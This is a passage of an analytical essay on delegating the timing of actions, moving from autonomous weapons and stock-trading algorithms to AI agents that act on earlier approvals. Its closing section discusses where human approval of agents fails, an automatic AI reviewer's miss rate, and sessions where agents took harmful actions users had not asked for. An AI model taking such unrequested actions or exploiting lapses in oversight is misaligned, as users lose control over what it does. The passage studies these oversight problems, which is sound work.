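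That "and/or" lets a timer replace an off switch, so a munition that destroys itself after six hours would comply even if nobody could stop it during those hours. Such a timer would have helped the family who left the farmhouse at noon, exactly six hours after the operator had walked away, only if it had run out slightly early.

The restriction to military objects was gone from this list by July, to the ICRC's dismay. On September 3, in den Bosch also removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript of that day, he did so because some governments would not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, and "should" risked weakening existing duties.

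The clause on mission parameters seems to have disappeared in the last few hours of the talks. On the Friday afternoon, Türkiye was still explaining how it understood the clause. A week later, at a meeting to prepare for the convention's review conference, France said the report lacked, among other things, limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters. The meeting's transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute.

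This loss weakens any time limit. If a commander sets a weapon to stop after an hour but the software can extend its own mission, the weapon may keep operating past the hour.

Limits on duration and the provision for deactivation probably fared better and remained in some form in paragraph 36 of the adopted report, which deals with measures for human control. In the final week, Singapore's delegate still referred to duration, area, scale and types of targets as part of the draft, and Nigeria's delegate to timely deactivation. France did not list either subject among the gaps in the adopted report. According to Digital Watch, the experts had also agreed in an earlier report that states should limit the duration and scope of operations, so dropping the idea would have been a step back. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control, but Italy thought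 the report still had measures that put these concepts into practice.

The wording of the broad requirement also changed. When in den Bosch presented the report, he described the requirement as one of "control" and "human judgment", and Italy's delegate added that people can exercise these directly or indirectly. Setting a time limit in advance would count as indirect control. The campaigners' word "meaningful" was not in the December draft either. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the final session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

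### Canceling an attack that nobody can stop

Article 57(2)(b) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or specially protected, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The ICRC regards this duty as customary law, which would also bind states outside the protocol, such as Türkiye and the United States.

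The ICRC agrees with Boulanin and colleagues that when a weapon waits before striking, the attack starts at activation, so the duty begins then and lasts for the whole wait. It reasons that activation is the last point at which a person can assess whether the attack is lawful. It also cites the convention's protocol on mines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply as soon as soldiers lay the mine.

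Suppose a navy hides a missile launcher beside a strait, sets it to fire at one particular enemy patrol ship, and leaves. Four hours later the patrol ship rescues 60 passengers from a sinking ferry. Naval headquarters hears the distress call and knows which ship has the passengers aboard. It is now apparent that the attack might kill dozens of civilians for the sake of one small ship, so the navy has a duty to cancel it, but headquarters cannot do so because it has no radio link to the launcher.

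If headquarters had not been listening, nothing would have become apparent to anyone, and the duty to cancel would never have applied. If Article 57(2)(b) were the only rule, a navy could comply with it by making sure it learned nothing after activation, which would defeat the article's purpose.

Other parts of Article 57 prevent this. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target and take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods. If they could have fitted the launcher with a radio receiver, or a timer that switched it off after an hour, and did neither, they would have trouble arguing that they had taken all feasible precautions. So the navy's mistake would be in how it set up the attack, several hours before anyone heard of the ferry.

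The law does not require every weapon to have an abort function. Nobody can recall an artillery shell or an unguided bomb, and neither is unlawful for that reason. A shell is in the air for a minute or so, during which little usually changes. Even Wood accepts that longer intervals require greater precautions. A commander can partly compensate for the lack of an abort function by choosing a target whose status is stable, keeping civilians out of the area and setting an early expiry.

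This follows the ICRC's rule of judging all possible strikes in advance, but that rule covers only changes that a commander can "reasonably" foresee. Few commanders would foresee a ferry sinking beside the ship they meant to attack. An abort is most useful for such unforeseen events. An expiry time also protects against some of them by shortening the period in which they can happen, but it doesn't help with one that happens early.

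It is also unclear who has to check the target, and when. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* describes selection in NATO as a process with many stages, in which staff find a possible target, gather information about it, test the intelligence and confirm that the target is lawful. Several people may therefore have carefully verified the patrol ship, but they would all have finished their work before the ferry left port.

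### What governments and campaigners wanted next

Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It considers human control important but would let each state decide what form it takes. Russia also argued that these weapons can reduce the harm war does, which is possible where they are more accurate than the weapons they replace.

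The United States, which has also opposed a new binding treaty, praised the report's definition and its paragraphs on human judgment. It wanted experts to work for several more years on questions including how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review. It also suggested that governments share their practices voluntarily.

Türkiye accepted the report only with a statement of how it understood the text. It said that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. It had earlier asked for a sentence to this effect to be restored to the draft. Its objection to constant control is reasonable, because such a rule would forbid a torpedo that nobody can steer after launch, and hardly any government wants that. But states can reject constant control and still require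 that someone be able to stop a weapon that waits for hours, or that the weapon stop by itself.

Campaigners wanted much more. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) had argued that people can be meaningfully accountable for these weapons only if they have meaningful human control over them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the final report did not fully reflect the progress governments had made, but considered it a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty. The ICRC had said the same of the July draft and wanted negotiations in 2027. In September 2025, 42 countries had called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70.

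The review conference opened on November 16, 2026, and reached its decision on November 21, a day late. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the delegates could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. The conference decides by consensus, so the support of 70 countries was not enough. The delegates instead gave the experts two more years to work on an instrument and did not settle whether it would have legal force.

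The definition can still change during that time, because paragraph 25 allows later modification. Governments worried about dormant weapons can therefore propose a test of timing again. They would probably do better to ask for a time limit than for an exact moment, since Singapore's torpedo could meet a limit of a few minutes and a launcher left beside a road for six hours could not.

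## Stock orders whose timing is left to a broker or an algorithm

American stockbrokers already work under the kind of time limit that the Geneva drafts lacked. A customer may tell a broker what to buy and let the broker choose when, but by default that discretion expires at the end of the business day. Because the rule concerns people, it is a useful guide to how much control someone gives up by delegating only the timing.

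### A broker's freedom to choose the moment

FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, distinguishes between choosing a trade and timing it. *3260. Discretionary Accounts* requires a broker who wants to trade at their own discretion to get the customer's prior written authorization, which must name the person who will use it. The firm must also accept the account in writing, promptly approve each discretionary order, and review the account often for excessive trading.

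None of this applies if the broker chooses only the price or the time of an order for "a definite amount of a specified security". For example, a customer can ask for 200 shares of a named company and let the broker wait for a good price. The broker must record any use of this discretion on the order ticket. This discretion lapses at the end of the business day on which the customer gives it, unless the customer signs and dates an instruction to the contrary. FINRA last amended the rule in 2019, and the wording was unchanged as of April 2026.

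The exception is narrow because the worst abuses require more than a choice of timing. A broker who earns a commission on each trade has a reason to trade too often, but if the customer has fixed the security and the amount, there is only one order to fill. "Buy me a good technology stock" falls outside the exception because it leaves the choice of company to the broker. So does "sell some of my oil shares," which leaves open both the company and the amount.

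The rule doesn't include a reason for the expiry, but we can infer a possible reason from the formula in the first section. Suppose news that would change the customer's mind arrives once every five trading days on average. The chance that some arrives within one full trading day is 18%. Over a month of 21 trading days, it is more than 98%, so a broker who can wait that long is effectively also deciding whether to trade at all.

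Not every regulator has required an expiry. *Section 260.218.6* of the California Code of Regulations contained the same exception in 2024 with no time limit. FINRA itself lets institutions leave orders open until they cancel them, on a "not-held" basis, meaning the client won't hold the broker responsible for missing a better price. Letting institutions do this seems reasonable because an investment fund has staff who follow its open orders, whereas a private customer may forget one.

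### How an execution algorithm spreads out a sale

Large investors often leave the timing to an execution algorithm, a program that divides an order into small pieces and sends them to the market over time. Selling 100,000 shares at once would push the price down, because only a limited number of buyers are waiting near the current price. According to *Algorithmic Trading* (2026), a slide presentation by the consultancy iason, the program receives the order along with constraints such as a time horizon, a price limit and a maximum share of trading volume.

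The simplest kind of program sells at fixed times. For example, it might sell 500 shares every minute, which would complete a 100,000-share order in 200 minutes. Another kind sells a fixed percentage of the market's trading volume. If that percentage is 10% and the market trades 5,000 shares a minute, this program also sells 500 a minute and takes the same time. If the volume changes, only the second program changes its pace.

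| Shares the market trades per minute | Time to sell 100,000 at 10% of volume | Market share of a program selling 500 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 400 minutes | 20% |
| 5,000 | 200 minutes | 10% |
| 50,000 | 20 minutes | 1% |

The US stock market is open for 390 minutes a day, so in the quiet market in the first row, the volume-following program would leave some shares unsold at the close. The choice of timing method would therefore also affect how much gets sold.

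The VWAP (volume-weighted average price) algorithm combines the two ideas. It sizes each piece of the order by the average volume traded at that time of day in the past, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It therefore sells more at hours that are usually busy, but a sudden rush of trading today doesn't by itself change the schedule.

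All these programs release orders based on clock time or trading volume, neither of which was the person's reason for selling. Volume is the riskier trigger because it rises in a panic as well as on good news.

### Why European law names timing

MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, defines algorithmic trading partly by timing. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, quotes the definition as covering trading in which a computer algorithm determines parameters of an order, such as whether to start it, its timing, its price or its quantity, with limited or no human intervention. ESMA has confirmed that this includes programs that split orders into smaller ones before execution. The British definition, in the FCA Handbook's entry *algorithmic trading*, excludes systems that only pass orders on.

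A trade can still count as algorithmic when a person takes part in it. Under the British text in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, human intervention counts as limited if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders. An investor who chooses the share, the amount and whether to buy or sell is therefore still trading algorithmically if a program decides when to trade.

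The Pentagon's directive has almost the opposite effect, since it lists timing among the functions that a weapon can automate without senior review. Timing is also a detail under FINRA's rule, at least for a day. The two financial rules differ because FINRA's protects customers from their brokers, while the European law also protects everyone else in the market. A customer may not much mind whether a sale takes one minute or 200, but the speed of a large sale matters a great deal to others in the market.

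Firms that trade this way must monitor their programs and be able to stop them, two safeguards missing from the missile launcher that waited six hours beside a farmhouse. A regulation that the European Commission (2016) adopted under MiFID II requires firms to monitor their algorithms in real time while they send orders, and to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all unexecuted orders. British rules also require firms to set trading limits that prevent erroneous orders, and to fully test and properly monitor their systems.

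### The sale of 75,000 contracts on May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% in under five minutes and mostly recovered within the next fifteen. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), jointly investigated the "flash crash" and attributed it to unsettled markets and one very large automated sale. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the regulators' account in their study of the crash.

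The seller was a mutual fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed. It wanted to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, puts their value at over $4 billion. The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes.

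The program sold its 75,000 contracts so quickly because the market was so busy. The *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010) from CME Group, which runs the exchange, puts the day's volume at 5.7 million E-minis. Spread evenly over the six and a half hours when the stock market is open, that would be about 14,600 a minute, and a sale at 9% of volume would have taken 57 minutes. To finish in 20 minutes at that rate, the program needed a market trading nearly 42,000 a minute.

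The sale itself probably caused some of that volume. According to the SEC and CFTC staff, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, bought contracts and resold them to one another. Each resale added to the volume, and the program sold faster as volume rose.

A simple model gives an idea of how strong this effect could be. Let *B* be the number of contracts other people trade per minute for their own reasons, and *S* the number the program sells. Suppose each contract it sells leads to *m* further trades within the minute. The total volume is then *B* + (1 + *m*)*S*, and the program settles at the pace where its sales are 9% of that total:

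*S* = 0.09*B* / (1 − 0.09(1 + *m*)).

With no resales, the program sells about a tenth as much as the others trade. With five resales per contract, it sells twice as fast as with none, and with eight, almost five times as fast. At just over ten resales, the denominator reaches zero, and the program would keep accelerating until it had sold everything or something stopped it. These values of *m* are invented, but the model shows why a limit of 9% of volume may not limit the speed of a sale at all.

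According to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), the program started at 2:32 p.m., and the steep fall began at about 2:42. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically halted trading in E-minis for five seconds, and prices began to rise almost immediately afterward. Some shares continued to trade at absurd prices for a few minutes. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. The sale lasted about 20 minutes, so it must have continued through the halt and much of the recovery.

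*The Telltale Trade*, a trade-press commentary by Daly, calls the program a "fire-and-forget algorithm". The Pentagon's directive also uses "fire-and-forget" for missiles. The comparison is fair in one respect, since the program's instructions took no account of what the sale was doing to the market. Unlike a missile, though, the order could presumably be cancelled at any point, and the sellers evidently let it finish.

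A price limit might have defeated the purpose of the sale. CME Group describes the sale as a genuine hedge, meant to protect part of a $75 billion portfolio against a falling market. An investor who sells for that reason may want to keep selling as prices drop, and a limit 2% below the starting price could have left the portfolio unprotected in a real crash. A cap on the speed of selling would have suited this investor better. At no more than 1,250 contracts a minute, the sale would have taken at least an hour, however busy the market became.

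### How far the sale caused the crash

CME Group objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. The first figure is weak evidence because it compares 20 minutes of selling with a whole day of trading. The second is more relevant but still makes the sale look smaller than it was. It counts trades by high-frequency traders, who buy about as much as they sell, so most of their trades cancel out, whereas the fund's program only sold.

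Aldrich and colleagues examined every order in the E-mini market, not only completed trades, millisecond by millisecond. They found that the big sale, in the conditions of that day, was enough to explain the crash, and they built a simulation in which similar sales produce similar crashes. They were mainly testing the US government's 2015 allegation that Navinder Sarao, a London trader, contributed to the crash by placing large sell orders he never intended to complete. They found little or no relation between orders as far from the current price as his and later price movements, and concluded that his orders were unlikely to have caused the crash.

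Others have asked whether high-frequency traders were to blame. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. But, as *HFTs and Flash Events* notes in its review of the dispute, Kirilenko and colleagues also found that high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts just before the halt, when there were already few buyers, and that these sales coincided with the steepest part of the fall.

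In *The flash crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) point to a failure in the links between markets. Normally, traders called arbitrageurs buy where something is cheap and sell where it is expensive, which keeps prices aligned and connects sellers in one market with buyers in another. According to an article about the research in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, prices in different markets drifted apart just before the crash, and the first shares affected were also the first to crash. A large seller in one market then had to rely on buyers in that market alone. Menkveld and Yueshen consider their evidence suggestive and add that such a breakdown can be extremely expensive for the seller.

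These explanations differ mostly over whether the sale was enough by itself to cause the crash. Kyle and Obizhaeva include the crash among five they associate with large sales, and even Chilton, who wrote that there was "no one culprit", thought the markets "went into shock" when the sale began. Nobody can rerun the afternoon without the sale, and Aldrich and colleagues admit that researchers also can't see the instructions of the other algorithms that were trading.

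The fund's responsibility does not depend on settling this. Its staff chose a program that would sell faster as trading became more frantic, and they could have known it would do this without foreseeing a crash. A driver who speeds on an icy road is at fault for the speed even if another car's bad brakes contributed to the collision.

The effect of the five-second halt is also uncertain. Prices recovered right after it, but Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of some trades changed at about the same time. These reports had been reaching the market later and later, and once the delay passed 90 seconds, they began to carry a label marking them as late. The recovery started immediately afterward. Aldrich and colleagues offer the preliminary idea that traders may have come back because they could finally tell old prices from current ones.

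### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell European shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, the trader mistakenly typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

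The trader checked the total in a field that normally multiplied the number of units by the previous day's price. The price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 8:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. One warning concerned the size of the whole basket, but because of the missing prices it read only that the total "cannot be found". The trader overrode every warning that traders were allowed to override. Blocks that no trader could override removed $248 billion of orders. A final window showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

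After a few more rejections, $189 billion of orders went to a VWAP algorithm, which was to sell them over the rest of the day. The team that usually monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about oversized orders. As European shares fell, people on that desk phoned colleagues and searched the news to find out why. A third team sent an email about the problem at 9:31 and followed up four hours later.

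By then the trader had already stopped the sale. At 9:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had booked a client's trade correctly, the trader noticed an enormous and growing short position. The trader tried several times to cancel the order and succeeded at 9:10:30. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes of the start. Citigroup lost $48 million.

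The FCA fined the subsidiary £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Both regulators blamed the bank's controls more than the trader. The equivalent desk in New York had used an absolute limit on the value of a whole basket since 2013, and such a limit would have stopped the London order before it reached the market. Citigroup added one in London eleven days after the error.

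### When a delay helps

Slow execution saved the bank from a far greater loss. An algorithm told to finish in ten minutes would have done so before the trader noticed a problem. In just under 14 minutes, this one sold less than 1% of what it had received. A program selling at an even pace until 4:30 p.m. London time, when most of the exchanges involved close, would have sold about 3% by 9:10, or almost $6 billion. The actual figure was lower largely because automatic controls had suspended orders worth $163 billion along the way.

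In the weapon cases, a longer window mainly allowed more time for the facts to change. The May 2 order, however, was wrong from the start, and the window gave the trader time to discover the mistake. A delay can therefore make an action safer if the main risk is a mistake in the authorization, provided someone is watching and can cancel. Citigroup barely met that condition, since its monitoring teams missed the problem and the trader came across it while checking something else.

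A program can also be stopped after selling only part of an order, which limits the harm. Here the harm grew roughly in proportion to the time that passed, as the algorithm sold an average of about $100 million of shares a minute. At that rate it sold the intended $58 million in about the first 35 seconds, and about $350 million more in the three and a half minutes between the trader's discovery and the cancellation. The late abort still prevented over 99% of the sale, whereas a missile does all its damage at once, so aborting it even one second too late prevents nothing.

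Like the officer near Karbala who ordered the launchers to ready, the trader gave a valid instruction without understanding its effect. The order was for a definite amount of specified shares, as FINRA's exception requires, and the trader had confirmed it twice, yet nobody had decided to sell $189 billion of shares. Confirmation windows are weak evidence of a decision if people are used to clicking through them, whereas an absolute limit does not depend on anyone's attention.

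### What the financial rules would change for weapons

FINRA's requirement that an order name a specific security and a definite amount would classify some of the earlier cases differently from the Pentagon's definition. The operator who chose one truck gave a definite order, but the operator who approved an attack on eight tanks with only enough drones for four did not, because software had to choose which four. Under a rule like FINRA's, the second operator would have needed to give the software broader and more formal authority.

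The default expiry may be the most useful feature to copy. FINRA's rule applies a time limit automatically, and a customer has to act only to get a longer one. Under the Pentagon's directive, a commander who doesn't think about time sets no limit. The length would have to suit the setting, however. The missile aimed at the truck fired six hours after its operator left, so a permission that lasted until the end of the day would not have saved the family inside.

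Price limits are harder to transfer to weapons. A price is often one of the customer's reasons for trading, and a computer can read it exactly. A soldier's reasons for attacking a truck include who is in it, and a camera may not be able to detect that.

Exchanges have several automatic safeguards. Futures Fundamentals' *Market Protections of an Electronic Trade* lists the rejection of orders that are too large or too far from the market price, and a pause when prices move too fast. After the 2010 crash, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'*, the SEC and the exchanges began testing five-minute halts for any S&P 500 stock that moved by 10% within five minutes. Roff and Moyes accept intervention by another system as a form of control, so these halts qualify. But an exchange can stop everyone from trading because all the orders pass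 through its computers, and no one has that power over both sides of a battle.

Financial losses can also be compensated, at least in principle. The exchanges canceled thousands of trades that investors had made at absurd prices on May 6, 2010, and Citigroup bore its own loss in 2022. Some investors are not compensated. Those who sold shares in the few minutes when Citigroup's program had pushed prices down received less, and the fines did not go to them. Still, money can repair most of the damage, as it usually can when an AI agent buys the wrong thing for its user, so banks can reasonably accept hours of automated timing with a person checking now and then. Nobody can compensate the people an attack kills, so a weapon needs a shorter window or a more dependable abort than a stock order does.

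## AI agents that act later on an earlier approval

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser, a payment account or a command line. It works out each step as it goes, whereas a stock-trading algorithm follows a fixed formula once it has an order. An agent may also act on a user's approval weeks after the user gave it.

### Where a person can approve

The model at the center of an agent only produces text. To send an email, it writes a request that names a tool and fills in the recipient, subject and message. An ordinary program around the model reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request. No action is taken until the program runs the tool, so the program can stop and ask the user first.

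According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT shows the user a card describing the proposed action, and the user can decline it or allow it once. Some cards also let the user allow all future low-risk actions through the same account, or "always allow" supported actions. OpenAI gives no expiry date for these broader permissions.

A user can also approve a whole plan. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can present a plan for a task and wait for the user to accept it. Or the user can leave a standing instruction with a condition, such as to buy a coffee machine if its price drops below $300.

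The window differs greatly between cases. When a user approves a single action, it usually follows within seconds. According to jc-aiwiki, a site of research notes, an Anthropic study found that Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds at a stretch, but that by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of stretches lasted over 45 minutes. The self-driving company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A standing instruction can wait as long as its condition remains unmet. The table applies the formula from the first section to invented rates of change.

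| Approval | Window | Chance of a change, at one per day | At one per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single action | 5 seconds | 0.006% | 0.0002% |
| A plan for a long task | 45 minutes | 3% | 0.1% |
| An overnight run | 8 hours | 28% | 1% |
| A standing instruction | 2 weeks | almost 100% | 37% |

"Always allow" is not in the table because it delegates more than timing. The user has not authorized any particular action, so the agent chooses what to do as well as when. A stockbroker would need written authorization for that much freedom, because the one-day discretion over timing would not cover it.

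### Buying sneakers for a buyer who is away

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) sets technical rules that let shops and payment companies check what an agent has permission to buy. The first version covered buyers who are present, and version 0.2 also covers those who are absent. Working groups at FIDO, an industry body for secure logins, are now turning AP2 into a formal standard.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls a signed permission a mandate. It defines one mandate for what the agent may buy and another for the payment. Each can be open, which sets limits, or closed, which covers one finished basket at one price.

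*Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a guide by the payment company Worldline to an earlier version of the protocol, describes a shopper who wants limited-edition sneakers from a particular shop. The agent is to buy them the moment they go on sale next Tuesday, if they cost less than €250. Under version 0.2, the purchase would go roughly as follows.

Suppose the shopper gives the instruction on Friday and the agent drafts two open mandates. According to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol explained*, their limits can cover the shop, the items, the budget, the card and the dates on which the agent may buy. Here they allow one pair from one shop for less than €250, on Tuesday only. The mandates also contain a code that ties them to this agent, so no other agent can use them.

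The shopper reads the limits on a screen controlled by ordinary software rather than an AI model, then signs them. The protocol requires this separate screen because it assumes the agent could be untrustworthy. It also recommends the shortest expiry that leaves the agent time to finish, so these mandates might lapse at midnight on Tuesday.

At ten on Tuesday morning the sneakers go on sale for €240. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed description of the contents and price. The agent then creates closed mandates for this basket, adds a digital fingerprint of the shop's description to them, and signs them with its own key.

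The company that holds the shopper's payment details compares the payment with the shopper's limits and, if it fits, issues a payment credential. The shop confirms that the fingerprint matches and the basket is within the limits, then starts the payment. The shop's payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this basket. A payment of €260 would have failed. Fixed code must do all these checks, because a prompt might get a language model to allow an exception.

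The shop and the processor each send back a signed receipt. To prevent the agent from buying two pairs, it may not reuse the permission for another basket unless it has received a rejection. If there is a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the shopper allowed and what the agent bought. The agent shows each company only the limits that company needs to check, so the shop doesn't have to learn that the shopper would have paid almost €250.

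The protocol doesn't specify when the agent should buy. The agent has to watch for the release, and a purchase at 8 p.m. would pass the same checks as one at 10 a.m.

Suppose the shopper receives the same sneakers as a present on Sunday. On Tuesday the shop, price and date are within the limits, so the purchase goes through. The checks confirm that the shopper allowed it on Friday but don't test whether the shopper still wants it. The specification describes no step for withdrawing a signed mandate early, so the shopper would have to remember to tell the agent to stop.

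When the shopper is present, the shop prepares the basket first, and the shopper sees the actual item and total before signing the closed mandates. Payment follows within seconds of signing, and a shopper who already has the sneakers would decline to sign. However, the shopper has to be available. If the sneakers sell out in three minutes while the shopper is in a meeting, the shopper will miss them.

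OpenAI chose the second arrangement for the payment service it launched in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that every purchase requires a security check. The buyer reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The agent never receives the card number.

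OpenAI expects users to eventually approve purchases in advance by setting spending limits, time periods or categories of goods, according to a statement that Steele quotes. A spending limit for one pair of sneakers leaves only the timing and the exact price to the agent. But a monthly budget for "clothes" also lets the agent decide what to buy, and a time limit doesn't narrow that choice.

### What Dots do between conversations

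ChatGPT Wallet works with Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched on September 29, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as always on. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot has its own computer in the cloud and can keep working on a goal between conversations. For instance, it can update a presentation as new figures arrive, so the user's request is in effect a standing instruction with a condition. The user can pause the dot at any time.

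Dots also look for things to do. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a TV its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request "once you approve". This is the opposite of timing delegation, because the agent chooses when to ask and the user then decides whether to act. The user can check the current price before answering, but one who gets many such suggestions may start agreeing without checking.

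Which other actions need a click depends on the settings. In OpenAI's strictest setting for connected apps, ChatGPT asks before it reads anything. In the next, it reads freely but asks before making changes, and in the third it also takes low-risk actions without asking. The loosest setting removes the extra prompts. A user may be able to choose it for one app, but it isn't among the standard settings for a whole account.

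OpenAI lists actions that may need additional review, including sending messages, deleting files, making purchases and changing who can see something. The word "may" makes it unclear whether these actions always need review. The firmest commitment in OpenAI's documentation covers purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. The French company Mistral has a simpler rule. According to its *Safety and approvals*, Mistral's agent, Work, stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in a connected system.

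The headings of OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) indicate that users can also set their own rules for dots and that a separate check runs before a dot acts. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) reports that his dot began with little access and asked for more as his tasks required it. He found the requests natural and not annoying, and they made him comfortable with letting the dot do more. This is good design for a new user, but someone can grant a lot of standing access in small steps without ever considering the total.

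On December 2, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that those in the United States can now use Wallet too. Many more people will therefore soon be deciding what to approve, and there is some evidence on how well they will do it.

### How carefully people approve

Most of the evidence concerns programmers. By default, Claude Code used to require users' approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

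In early 2026, Anthropic analyzed millions of interactions to study how people approve AI agents' actions. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had used it 750 times. Anthropic interprets this as trust growing gradually, but its study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that some people may be changing a default they never liked. People who trust the tool are also more likely to keep using it long enough to reach 750 sessions, so the figures don't prove that individual users become more willing to approve actions automatically.

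By August 2026, Anthropic had reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, since a careful person would also approve 97% if only 3% of the requests were bad. It is more worrying that about half of the people using Claude Code from a command line had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking. Nearly all of those people had a rule broad enough to permit almost anything, such as one allowing any program written in Python. Such a rule, added in March to run one harmless script, would still let a very different script run in September.

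Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice danger. The testers knew the work only as a coding study. Partway through the session, each tester saw one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would have run if they had approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the prompt came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

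Anthropic gave the same commands to its "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action before it runs. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and missed 116. The testers caught only six of those 116, so the two together would have stopped 943. The testers would have caught about 16 if they had spotted the missed commands as often as they spotted dangerous commands in general. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to recognize too.

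The experiment probably understates how well people review commands. The testers had nothing to lose if a command deleted the made-up project they were working on, and people may read more closely when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also sells the product and was defending a decision to ask users less often. Still, a 5% refusal rate leaves a lot of room for improvement, and low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes didn't change.

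Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

Users reject 39% of plans, a much higher rate than for single commands. They may not be reading plans more carefully, but a plan describes a purpose they can judge, which a prompt to run one command among hundreds often doesn't. Designers therefore face a tradeoff between frequent approvals, which are recent but which people barely look at, and a single approval at the start, which gets more attention but has longer to go out of date.

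In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. OpenAI's *Permission modes* describes a similar choice among user approval, automatic review and full access, and warns that the automatic reviewer can make mistakes.

### When an approval goes stale

Even a carefully considered approval can become outdated before an agent acts on it. Suppose a web designer tells an agent on Monday to delete a folder of old layouts once the new site is live. The launch slips to Thursday, and on Wednesday a colleague saves the only copy of the new logo in that folder. On Thursday the agent deletes the folder, as instructed. The designer had approved the deletion with only the folder's Monday contents in mind.

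Recipients can change in the same way. A manager may approve a salary summary for an agent to send to a mailing list at the end of the month. If someone adds an outside contractor to the list on the 28th, the summary still goes to the approved address but also reaches a person the manager had no reason to consider.

The price is the easiest part of a purchase to watch, but it can stay the same while the terms get worse, as when a $180 hotel room no longer comes with free cancellation. The price of a coffee machine may also drop below $300 because its maker has found that it overheats. The order to buy a falling share in the first section has the same problem.

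Unlike an order with only a price limit, an agent can take account of new information before it buys the sneakers. It can read a recall notice, and if it has access to the user's messages, it might also find out that the user's sister has already bought them. It could then ask before buying. But the user has to give the agent access to private messages, and the agent has to judge what counts as a reason to stop. If it judges wrongly, the user may miss a purchase they wanted without ever learning why.

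### What helps, and what it costs

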